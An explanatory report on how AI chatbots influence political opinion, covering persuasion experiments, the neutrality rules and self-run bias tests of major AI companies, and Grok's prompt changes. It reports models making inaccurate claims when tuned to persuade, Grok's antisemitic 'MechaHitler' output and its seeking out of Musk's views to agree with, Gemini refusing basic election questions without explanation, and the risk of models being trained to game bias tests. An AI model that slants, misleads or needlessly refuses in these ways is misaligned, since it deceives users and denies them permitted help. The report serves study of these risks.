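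Some models are more persuasive than others. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had chatbots from four companies argue about immigration or against raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15. Velez and colleagues cite this work as evidence that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

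A model can also affect politics by getting people to act on opinions they already have. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Across two studies with 14,779 participants, signing rates were 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points higher than among people who had chatted about something neutral. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

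The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Telling a model to provide information was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign a petition. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. An assistant might therefore affect an election without changing anyone's mind, and most experiments would not detect this effect because they measure only opinions.

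### Slant without an open argument

An assistant's slant can come from a hidden instruction, as in the UBI experiment, or from training, without anyone asking for it. The evidence that slant influences people is much stronger for instructed slant than for slant from training.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with a hidden liberal instruction, a hidden conservative instruction, or neither. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and the model commented on their plans. Democrats who worked with the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who worked with the liberal model cut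 public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

Of those given a biased model, 54 percent recognised that it was biased, and their opinions moved about as much as those of participants who didn't. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, and it measured only immediate effects. A test that Velez and colleagues ran before their main experiment suggests that such effects can last. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can noticeably shift opinion once the user is discussing the subject.

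*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that models can influence voters without being told to persuade them. The researchers recruited 935 registered US voters while Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. Most had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, all of which tended to favour Biden. The other 240 wrote down their own thoughts. Among those who talked to a model, the average lean towards Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 percent, and his lead in a simulated vote grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. The lead exaggerates the change because it counts someone who leans 51 to 49 as a full vote. Compared with writing down thoughts, talking to a model increased the lean towards Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

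It isn't clear that the models' bias caused the shift. Llama 3 was the most favourable to Biden, yet it moved Trump supporters least. The researchers also measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the shift could have been brief.

A larger experiment with newer models found no such influence. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, often after a three-minute chat with a model. They chose models whose earlier answers on the topic had leaned strongly one way. When these models behaved naturally, they had no detectable effect on participants' opinions, and the data ruled out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter. When the researchers told the same models to argue for a side, the effect was 10.6 percentage points larger.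 A model told to present both sides had no measurable effect either.

The result for uninstructed models is harder to interpret because users may not have seen much of the models' measured lean. Only half of the models' conversations ended on the side that this lean predicted. A model can lean left on a questionnaire and still discuss taxes fairly even-handedly. Small effects could also build up over years of use, though Velez and colleagues found no sign of this in eight weeks.

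### A view given on request

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an assistant directly answering a user who asks for its view on the minimum wage. In Fisher and colleagues' budget task, 48 percent of participants asked for the model's opinion, but they also received its slanted comments, so we can't separate the effect of the opinion from that of the comments. When participants were learning about unfamiliar policies instead, only about 6 percent asked for its opinion.

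The closest evidence on length comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, in which some participants read a 200-word argument written by a model. The argument moved opinion by 6 to 7 points, about two-thirds as much as a conversation did. But the model had written it to persuade, whereas an assistant asked for its view might give two sentences and mention the other side. Landes and colleagues' experiments on moral advice suggest that even a bare recommendation can influence people, at least on everyday dilemmas. So a view given on request probably has some effect, but presumably a smaller one than a conversation designed to persuade.

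Researchers could easily test this by having participants ask an assistant about a policy and then ask what it thinks. Each participant would be randomly assigned an assistant that declines to say, gives a one-sentence view, or gives a view with reasons and the best objection. A survey a month later would show whether any difference between the groups lasted. The sample would have to be large, because a one-sentence view may have only a small effect.

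Such requests may be rare, at least about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5 percent of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation.

### When influence is objectionable

An assistant whose views influence people has not necessarily done anything wrong. Joan opposed a carbon tax because she thought it would hurt poor households, and learning that the government would return the money gave her a good reason to change her mind. An assistant that could never change anyone's mind would have to withhold facts like that. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give the example of a refusal that prevents members of a minority from learning their rights. Argyle, in *Political persuasion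 by artificial intelligence*, observes that democratic government depends on persuasion, provided that people can consider reliable information about many positions.

Anyone who objects to an assistant's influence has to say what is wrong with how it works, and the clearest answer is falsehood. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

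The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. An honest assistant could therefore still be persuasive, but a developer that trained an assistant only for persuasion would probably make it less honest.

Concealing an aim to persuade is objectionable even when every statement is true. Someone who asks a chatbot about saving money and gets a planned argument for UBI hasn't agreed to be lobbied, and can't allow for the chatbot's aim because they don't know about it. Influence is least concealed when the person has asked for the chatbot's view. The objection to concealment is a value claim that doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so the tiny shift that Velez and colleagues measured doesn't answer it. Disclosure would help, though perhaps not much,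 since the strongest warning that DiGiuseppe and Robison gave people about ChatGPT's bias left most of its persuasive effect intact.

An openly stated and carefully argued view can still be objectionable if everyone hears the same one. A newspaper columnist who supports a higher minimum wage influences readers, but other columnists disagree, and some of their influence cancels out. If one assistant gives millions of people the same recommendation, nothing in the product offsets it, and any mistake about the policy's effect on jobs pushes them all in the same direction. Some people would object to a company having this power even if its recommendation were right. How much power it would have depends on how small effects on individuals add up.

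### From an average effect to a national vote

The following calculation is illustrative, and several of its inputs are guesses. Suppose 100 million people vote in a referendum on raising the minimum wage, and one popular assistant recommends voting yes to everyone who asks. Applying the 21 percent from the UBI experiment to the whole electorate would give 21 million extra votes. A more realistic estimate needs four assumptions:

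1. Ten percent of voters ask the assistant about the referendum, which is 10 million people. (About 8 percent of American adults were using chatbots for election information in October 2026.)
2. Half of them would otherwise have voted no, which leaves 5 million who could switch.
3. The recommendation persuades 21 percent of those, as many as the full conversation about UBI did, which gives 1.05 million.
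4. Forty percent of the effect lasts until polling day, as it roughly did after a month in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. That leaves 420,000.

The yes vote rises by 0.42 percentage points. Because each switch also takes a vote from the other side, the gap between the sides changes by 0.84 points. This would reverse a defeat by 50.3 percent to 49.7 but would make no difference to most results. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

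| Change | Rise in the yes vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only 1 percent of voters ask | 0.04 |
| 40 percent of voters ask | 1.7 |
| A short recommendation is a quarter as persuasive as a full conversation | 0.1 |
| Everyone asks on polling day, so nothing fades | 1.05 |
| An equally popular assistant recommends voting no | About 0 |

The third assumption is the most doubtful. People know more about the minimum wage than about UBI, and Velez and colleagues expect those who raise politics with a chatbot to be especially engaged and hard to persuade. The calculation also leaves out turnout. The total could be higher if the recommendation encourages existing supporters of the rise to vote, as the petition experiments suggest it might.

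A hidden slant has a smaller effect on each person, but it works without anyone asking for an opinion. Suppose 40 percent of voters use the assistant for any purpose, and for eight weeks it slips in arguments for voting yes. If half of these users would otherwise have voted no, applying the 1 percent shift from the UBI experiment to that half raises the yes vote by 0.2 points. The 1 percent figure already allows for users who never saw the message, but it is uncertain enough that the true increase could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7 points. The 0.2-point estimate is twice the 0.1 points from a short recommendation in the table, so a company that forbade its assistant to state opinions could still have more influence through slant than it would have had by allowing them.

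## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tell their models to do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tell their models not to volunteer opinions on contested questions. They differ more on who can change that default and how they check that the models follow it.

### The order of authority at OpenAI

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec. In the version from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict:

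1. **Root.** Nobody can override these rules in a conversation, not even OpenAI. Most of them prohibit serious harm.
2. **System.** OpenAI sets these rules and can vary them between products, or for groups such as teenagers.
3. **Developer.** These instructions come from a business that builds on the model (OpenAI calls this business the "developer").
4. **User.** These come from the person in the chat.
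5. **Guideline.** The model can drop these defaults when the context suggests it should. Asking it to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

The main rule on politics, "Assume an objective point of view", is a user-level default, so a business or a user can override it, but only with an explicit instruction. A user who mentions that she belongs to a union hasn't given one, so ChatGPT should describe the minimum-wage debate to her as it would to anyone else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults like objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", and that requiring an instruction keeps any change visible.

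This is in effect a rule against accommodation. OpenAI adds that personalisation in ChatGPT must never override anything above the guideline level. The Princeton group found that ChatGPT's memory moved answers towards the user's party, so ChatGPT was breaking OpenAI's rules, though only slightly on average.

OpenAI gives businesses more freedom. In one of its examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The model should say no and argue against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The union and the restaurant trade association could likewise have their chatbots argue their positions on the minimum wage, and the example doesn't require either organisation to tell users whose views they are getting. OpenAI does prohibit some forms of deception in its usage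 policies, and it rules out using its models for large-scale manipulation.

OpenAI has pledged never to use system messages, its standing instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. The pledge rules out hidden instructions like the one in Velez and colleagues' experiment on universal basic income. It doesn't cover bias from training, and outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI is keeping it. It still has some value, because an employee who saw such an instruction could point to the public promise it broke.

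### What ChatGPT should do with a contested question

OpenAI tells its models to answer factual questions with the best-supported evidence. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural views involved without taking a stance. But they should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

This is close to Hand's criterion for which questions are open. OpenAI also warns against false neutrality. It says that if a user asks for a one-word answer on whether it would be okay to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war, the model should answer yes. A model that followed this guidance wouldn't have given Gemini's answer about Musk and Hitler.

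OpenAI tells its model to give a balanced answer when a user asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. Its sample answer has one paragraph on public services and fairness, another on investment and capital flight, and a final sentence on weighing revenue, economic effects and values. OpenAI accepts two replies when a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action. In one, the model calls the topic complex and describes both sides. The other begins "I don't have any opinions on that".

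The second reply is questionable because it is unclear whether a model's lean counts as an opinion, and OpenAI also tells its models not to mislead users. An assistant could be just as reticent by saying that it doesn't share views on such questions, without making a doubtful claim about itself.

OpenAI also gives its models an example of how to respond when a user keeps pushing. The user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, saying they will be punished otherwise. The assistant says it is flipping an imaginary coin and answers "yes", so the answer gives no information about which side is right.

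OpenAI's rules forbid a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and they count "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering. They also count refusing to discuss controversial topics as steering, because silence favours the status quo. Wood and Halley made much the same complaint about neutral universities.

When a question has several sides, OpenAI tells its models to give the strongest arguments for each and allocate space "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two standards can conflict. Suppose half the public believes that tax cuts pay for themselves, but hardly any economists do. The claim would get about half the answer if space were allocated by acceptance, but only a sentence or two if it were allocated by evidence. The level of acceptance also depends on which country's public OpenAI means.

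All this applies only when nobody has asked for a one-sided answer. If a user asks for an argument that cities should ban buildings over three storeys, or for a critique of OpenAI, the model should write it.

The first Model Spec put more weight on avoiding influence. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as a default. If a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the ideal reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the assistant wasn't there to persuade the user. OpenAI marked a reply that firmly corrected the user as worse.

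The 2025 version lists a nearly identical reply as a violation when a user says that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change their mind. Unlike the first user, this one asked to be persuaded, but OpenAI's main concern still seems to have moved from whether the assistant changes people's minds to whether it has an agenda. This is an improvement, since plain facts can change people's minds, as they did Joan's. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no later changes to the rules on political neutrality, up to August 2026.

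### Adjudicating morality

OpenAI gives several reasons for these rules. *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says the company wants people to "make up their own minds" without a model steering them towards a worldview. In 2026 OpenAI added that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

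OpenAI doesn't want to rule on morality, and it uses this to explain why its models follow instructions instead of pursuing the good of humanity as they see it. The same argument also supports having its assistant, which talks to hundreds of millions of people, not take a position on policies such as the minimum wage.

But OpenAI can't avoid all moral judgments. Its staff decided that the legality of euthanasia is an open question and the legality of slavery isn't. OpenAI concedes that working out what it means for a model to be "helpful and safe" involves value judgments. Its argument is still a good reason to make as few of these judgments as possible and to publish them, which the Model Spec partly does.

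### OpenAI's test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal version through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal question asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one says the country is "being invaded".

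A grading model scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. When the models were biased, they mostly gave opinions of their own, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's language, and they rarely refused to answer.

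OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure understates the problem because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 5 percent of responses are political, the low end of Nagler's range for chatbot queries, then 0.01 percent of all responses is 1 in 500 of the political ones. That rate is still low, but it depends on the grader detecting every biased answer.

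*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an article on the test, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and only targets certain behaviours. OpenAI would reply that the five behaviours are its "operational definition", meaning a definition in terms of what it can measure. This is a reasonable start, since there is no agreed general definition, but a low score shows only that a model avoids those five behaviours.

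Suppose an assistant is polite, gives no opinion and describes both sides, but always quotes the lowest credible estimate of job losses from a minimum-wage rise. The grader would need the full range of estimates to detect the problem. The definition also assumes that an assistant shouldn't give opinions, because any political view that the model presents as its own counts as bias, however moderate or well supported. Someone who thinks assistants should give their views on request would reject that part of the test.

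OpenAI left out answers that use web search, where the choice of sources can add a slant. Truth Social's chatbot is an extreme example. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, it cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, although its answers to political quizzes were still left of centre.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic says it wants Claude to be politically even-handed, which means treating opposing views with equal depth and quality of analysis. In November 2025 it explained how it pursues this aim and published a test of it. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* that Claude's system prompt tells it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and to use neutral terms. Claude should also be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing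 a view well enough that people who hold it would think one of them had written the description.

Anthropic also trains Claude not to imply that one ideology is better than another. Businesses that build chatbots on Claude usually write their own system prompts instead of using Anthropic's, so only the effects of training carry over.

A rule against unsolicited opinions doesn't settle what Claude should do when a user asks for one, as the user in the minimum-wage example does. The quizzes that Brookings gave to seven chatbots in 2025 provide some evidence. Researchers asked each chatbot to choose among fixed answers to 78 political questions, and repeated the instruction up to five times if it declined. Most gave in after one or two reminders. Claude Sonnet 4 usually chose an answer and always added context. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, mostly declined, and sometimes said that it had picked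 an answer arbitrarily because the researchers insisted. (Brookings calls this refusal, though some of it was probably reticence.)

Anthropic's own test uses pairs of prompts, one favouring a left-leaning perspective and the other a right-leaning one, and grades how evenly the model treats them, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*. A pair might ask for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and an essay against it. A model that writes three good paragraphs for one side and a summary full of caveats for the other has treated them unequally. The test also measures how well models engage with opposing perspectives and how often they refuse.

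Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Llama 4 66 percent. (Axios gives 95 percent for Sonnet 4.5, presumably because of rounding.) These results are for 2025 models, and OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. The test covered only American politics and single exchanges, so it would miss a model that starts out balanced but gradually shifts toward the user's views.

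A model can score well on the paired-prompt test and still lean left or right when someone forces it to choose. For example, a model might agree with the left-wing answer to every question in a quiz but write equally good essays for both sides when users ask. The quiz would place it on the far left, even though it would score close to 100 percent on the paired prompts.

Grok scored 96 percent on Anthropic's test, although one of the Brookings quizzes classed it as an "establishment liberal". On the other quiz, Grok had moved to the right since earlier testing. The two quizzes gave different results for where it leans, so there is little reason to treat either result as its true position.

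The paired prompts are probably the better guide for most users, because people ask an assistant for help with an essay or an explanation of a bill far more often than they ask it to fill in a multiple-choice questionnaire. But an assistant also makes choices the user never sees, such as which studies to mention first. A political lean could affect these choices without making the essays any less even, because the user asked for one-sided essays.

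Equal treatment can also be a mistake, because two equally confident essays would misrepresent evidence that clearly favours one side. Axios cites studies in which models focused on accuracy can seem politically biased because the facts on some contested issue favour one side. A developer that trained only for a high score on paired prompts would have some incentive to weaken the better-supported essay.

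### Google's guidelines and its caution about elections

Google published guidelines for Gemini's behaviour in July 2024, as Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) reported. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* says that Gemini should follow users' directions without conveying any particular opinion "unless you tell it to", and should present several points of view on divisive topics. It should write a letter on how lower taxes help communities if someone asks for one, but if asked for arguments that the moon landing was fake, it should first explain that the landing was real.

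This is close to OpenAI's approach but looser in one detail. Google says that a user who asks for an opinion "without sharing your own" should get a range of views, but doesn't say what should happen if the user has shared one. Google also tells Gemini not to pass judgment on the user's point of view. Together, these rules could easily lead a model to agree with a user who has already taken a side. OpenAI reduces this risk by requiring an explicit instruction, and also says ChatGPT shouldn't simply echo the user.

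Gemini has also been far more cautious about elections than Google's guidelines suggest. *Gemini's Political Question Limits* (2025) describes TechCrunch's March 2025 tests, in which Gemini often replied that it couldn't answer questions about elections and political leaders. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI answered the same questions. A reviewer for Android Authority approved of Gemini's caution on health and money but called its blocking of basic political questions too restrictive.

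Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* lists the kinds of output Gemini should avoid, such as instructions for self-harm, but doesn't mention elections or political leaders. Google says that when its guidelines stop Gemini from answering, it tries to be clear about why, but the stock reply in TechCrunch's tests gave no reason. Someone who read only the published rules would have expected Gemini to say who was standing in an election, and couldn't have told whether the refusal was a policy or a fault.

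Google may have had good reasons for the block, since a false statement about a polling date could stop someone from voting. An assistant that refuses everyone also doesn't favour either party in what it tells them. But OpenAI defines an unjustified political refusal as a form of bias, so it could count as a failure the same behaviour that Google might consider the safest kind of neutrality.

### Companies grading their own models

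OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a test, ran it on their own models and announced the results. Both companies have a strong interest in scoring well. Anthropic published its scores a few months after President Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy ideologically biased AI, and while David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was accusing the company of pushing liberal ideology. Roytburg reports that Anthropic began training Claude to be even-handed in early 2024, before the order, but the pressure probably influenced when it announced its scores.

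OpenAI's arrangement is the more awkward of the two because GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested. Even if it doesn't deliberately favour itself, a model that overlooks an argument against rent control when writing an answer may well overlook it again when grading that answer. The grader is therefore likely to be better at catching stated opinions than omissions. OpenAI checked the grader against sample answers, but it had written those itself to illustrate its own idea of objectivity.

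OpenAI also built the test partly to train its models. Training on a test can make a model better at what the test measures, or only better at the test. If GPT-5 learned to avoid phrases that a grader would mark as personal opinions, its score would fall even if its choice of facts became no fairer. OpenAI's 30 percent improvement could be a mixture of both.

Brookings objects more generally that neither company has been transparent enough about its test for outsiders to know whether a developer could game it or whether the two tests measure the same thing. It notes that OpenAI gave little detail about the 500 prompts and no way to reproduce the results. This criticism is fair of OpenAI but less so of Anthropic, which put its test online under an open-source licence. Anthropic also reported that Gemini and Grok scored higher than Claude, which suggests that it didn't rig the test in Claude's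 favour.

Anyone can rerun Anthropic's test, but they will be using Anthropic's idea of even-handedness. The company acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", and both it and Brookings have called for a shared standard. In March 2026 OpenAI released a public set of tests that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible. It uses few examples, so it reveals little about any one political subject.

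The public could grade models' answers instead of the companies. Hall, whose study with Westwood and Grimmer had thousands of Americans judge models' answers, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that developers could adjust their models in response to such judgments. But people are no better than a grading model at noticing what an answer leaves out, and may be worse. Independent audits that check answers against the evidence would help more, and a developer could make them easier by publishing its system prompts and giving auditors access to the app that people use.

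### The companies' reasons and the four arguments

OpenAI relies most on legitimacy, in the senses of both trust and authority. It says that people can use ChatGPT to learn only if they trust it to be objective. Its reluctance to rule on moral questions and its statement that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it" are about authority.

OpenAI uses half of the argument from expertise. It argues that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" on questions of ethics and values. Ruth and Daniel's disagreement over the carbon tax is a good example. OpenAI doesn't claim that its models know too little about taxes or wages.

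The argument about dissent appears only in an altered form. OpenAI wants to protect users' freedom to form their own opinions, which it calls a core part of human autonomy, whereas the original argument is about protecting an institution's dissenting members.

Anthropic gives fairness to opposing viewpoints as its reason, according to Axios and Roytburg. This is closest to the argument from legitimacy, though neither account makes clear whether Anthropic cares more about keeping people's trust or about the limits of its own authority. Neither Axios nor Roytburg reports that Anthropic cited the limits of Claude's expertise or the protection of dissenters.

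Google's main reason for balance is service to the customer, which isn't one of the four. It says that on divisive topics "you likely want" a balanced answer. If most users wanted an assistant with strong opinions, this reason would favour building one. Google comes close to the argument from expertise when it tells Gemini to present differing views where there is no clear answer, but its example, whether North or South Dakota is the better state, isn't a policy question.

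The companies also have reasons for neutrality like those Casey and Ginsburg give for corporate silence. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of the Model Spec, and Google says that Gemini's answers don't necessarily reflect Google's beliefs. As with other firms, these reasons hold only while neutrality harms the company less than taking sides would.

None of the three companies cites a chilling effect as a reason for neutrality. OpenAI comes closest when it counts dismissing a user's viewpoint as bias, but a user who feels dismissed by a chatbot can still say what they like. The omission makes sense for private chats but matters more in schools and workplaces. OpenAI's limits on personalisation are binding only in its own consumer products, though it encourages businesses and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them.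 An employer could therefore have its chatbot argue against unions, and employees might keep quiet in response.

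## Grok, and what models choose when made to pick a candidate

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say they want their models to stay out of political arguments by default. Elon Musk has wanted something different from Grok, the chatbot that his company xAI launched in 2023. He has complained in public about particular political answers, and xAI has then changed Grok's instructions. This makes Grok the closest case so far to a developer giving its model a political line. (SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, and the business is now SpaceXAI.)

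### What Musk asked for and what xAI wrote

Grok's official aims are "political neutrality" and being "maximally truth-seeking", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Musk also seems to want it to agree with him. In 2025 Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Here & Now (2025) reports that the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his frequent concerns. In early 2026 he promoted a new version as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" about whether America is on stolen land. Grok had answered no, while ChatGPT and Claude eventually answered yes and Gemini called the issue complex, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

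xAI has mostly made its changes through the system prompt, which is quick and cheap to edit. In February 2025, X users noticed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that an xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a recent hire from OpenAI and said that Musk had no part in it. In May an employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok began raising the subject with people who hadn't asked. xAI then promised to publish its prompts, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

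Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that by July the prompt told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. A copy of the prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), also tells Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they are "well substantiated with empirical evidence". It allows Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective question.

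The New York Times tested the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the successive prompts. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. A business version of Grok, which ran without these instructions, answered much as ChatGPT and Gemini did. So xAI's instructions produced a slant, but Musk couldn't fully control its direction.

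The changes also affected empirical claims. In June, Grok said that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, which several studies support, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". Under the July instructions, Grok said that the data associated the left with more violent incidents. Both answers could be true, since one is about deaths and the other about the number of incidents, but Grok's choice of measure changed within a month while the evidence stayed the same.

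### The "MechaHitler" episode

In early July 2025, Grok made antisemitic remarks on X, praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction.

xAI put that instruction back on 15 July, so the company evidently didn't think it was the main cause, despite the timing. xAI instead blamed a sentence that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison found that this sentence was missing from the prompts xAI had published. If the company's account is right, anyone who relied on the published prompts would have missed the instruction responsible. But the sentence can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't mention Hitler or Jews. Grok's training, or the posts it was replying to, must also have contributed.

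Grok 4, which Musk released on 9 July, had another fault. xAI explained that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what Musk or xAI had said so it could agree with the company. xAI said this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" (The Decoder, 2025). The company told Grok to rely on independent analysis and "provide your own reasoned perspective" (Willison, 2025).

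xAI told Grok to have a view and give it, which is close to the opposite of OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT. But it is hard to call that view independent when xAI trained Grok. PolitiFact reports that Musk had asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in developing Grok.

Grok didn't become reliably conservative in 2025. In late summer, Americans still rated its answers the furthest left of the models tested. In November, PJ Media (2025), a conservative site, complained that Grok was recommending a straight Democratic vote to people who showed it a sample Virginia ballot. Two studies from 2026 found that Grok leaned right.

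### Writing about Swedish politics

Before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology tested six models on writing tasks that voters might set them. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) combined 107 issues with 77 tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or a tweet, and used a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version of each combination. The models produced about 148,000 texts in Swedish, and a seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified how far each text supported the proposal. The researchers used the neutral versions to score each model on each issue, from −2 (complete opposition) to +2 (complete support).

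Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar scores across the issues. GPT was the most balanced, with mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Deport foreigners immediately, even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
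| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

Supposedly moderate models favoured imprisoning children, probably because even the neutral prompts could invite support, as in "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. Grok was the most inclined to give the support a prompt invited, writing one-sided support on 50 issues. That could explain some of its high scores, but not why it opposed a third legal gender when the others supported one.

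All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's main centre-left party, though Grok was practically as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The scoring also partly explains why most models appear near the middle. The parties had to agree or disagree with each proposal, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score zero on every proposal and be closest to whichever party held the mildest positions.

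Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's scores with its owner. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), she says that Musk wants the model closer to his own views and that its texts reflect more of those values. But the paper warns that such patterns may come from safety policies, system instructions or training data and aren't direct evidence of an ideology. The team also hasn't finished checking Gemini's classifications against human judgments.

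### Forced to name a candidate

In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races. It queried the models through the API and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report. The two models agreed in less than a tenth of the races.

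These percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report based on Convovo's public data, explains that each model gave three answers for each of 479 races, 1,437 in all. GPT declined to choose in 313 of these and Grok in 375. When refusals are counted, GPT named the Democrat in 75 percent of answers and Grok named the Republican in 66 percent.

A forced choice also shows how consistent a lean is, but not how strong. A model that rated every Democrat at 51 and every Republican at 49 would pick the Democrat every time. A model that favours one party's policies will also usually favour its candidates, so the hundreds of races weren't separate judgments. This may be why GPT favoured Democrats so heavily while the GPT model in the Swedish study wrote mostly balanced texts, although that was an earlier model and a different country.

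Still, the choices were not arbitrary. If GPT had flipped an imaginary coin, as in OpenAI's example, about half of its picks would have been Republicans.

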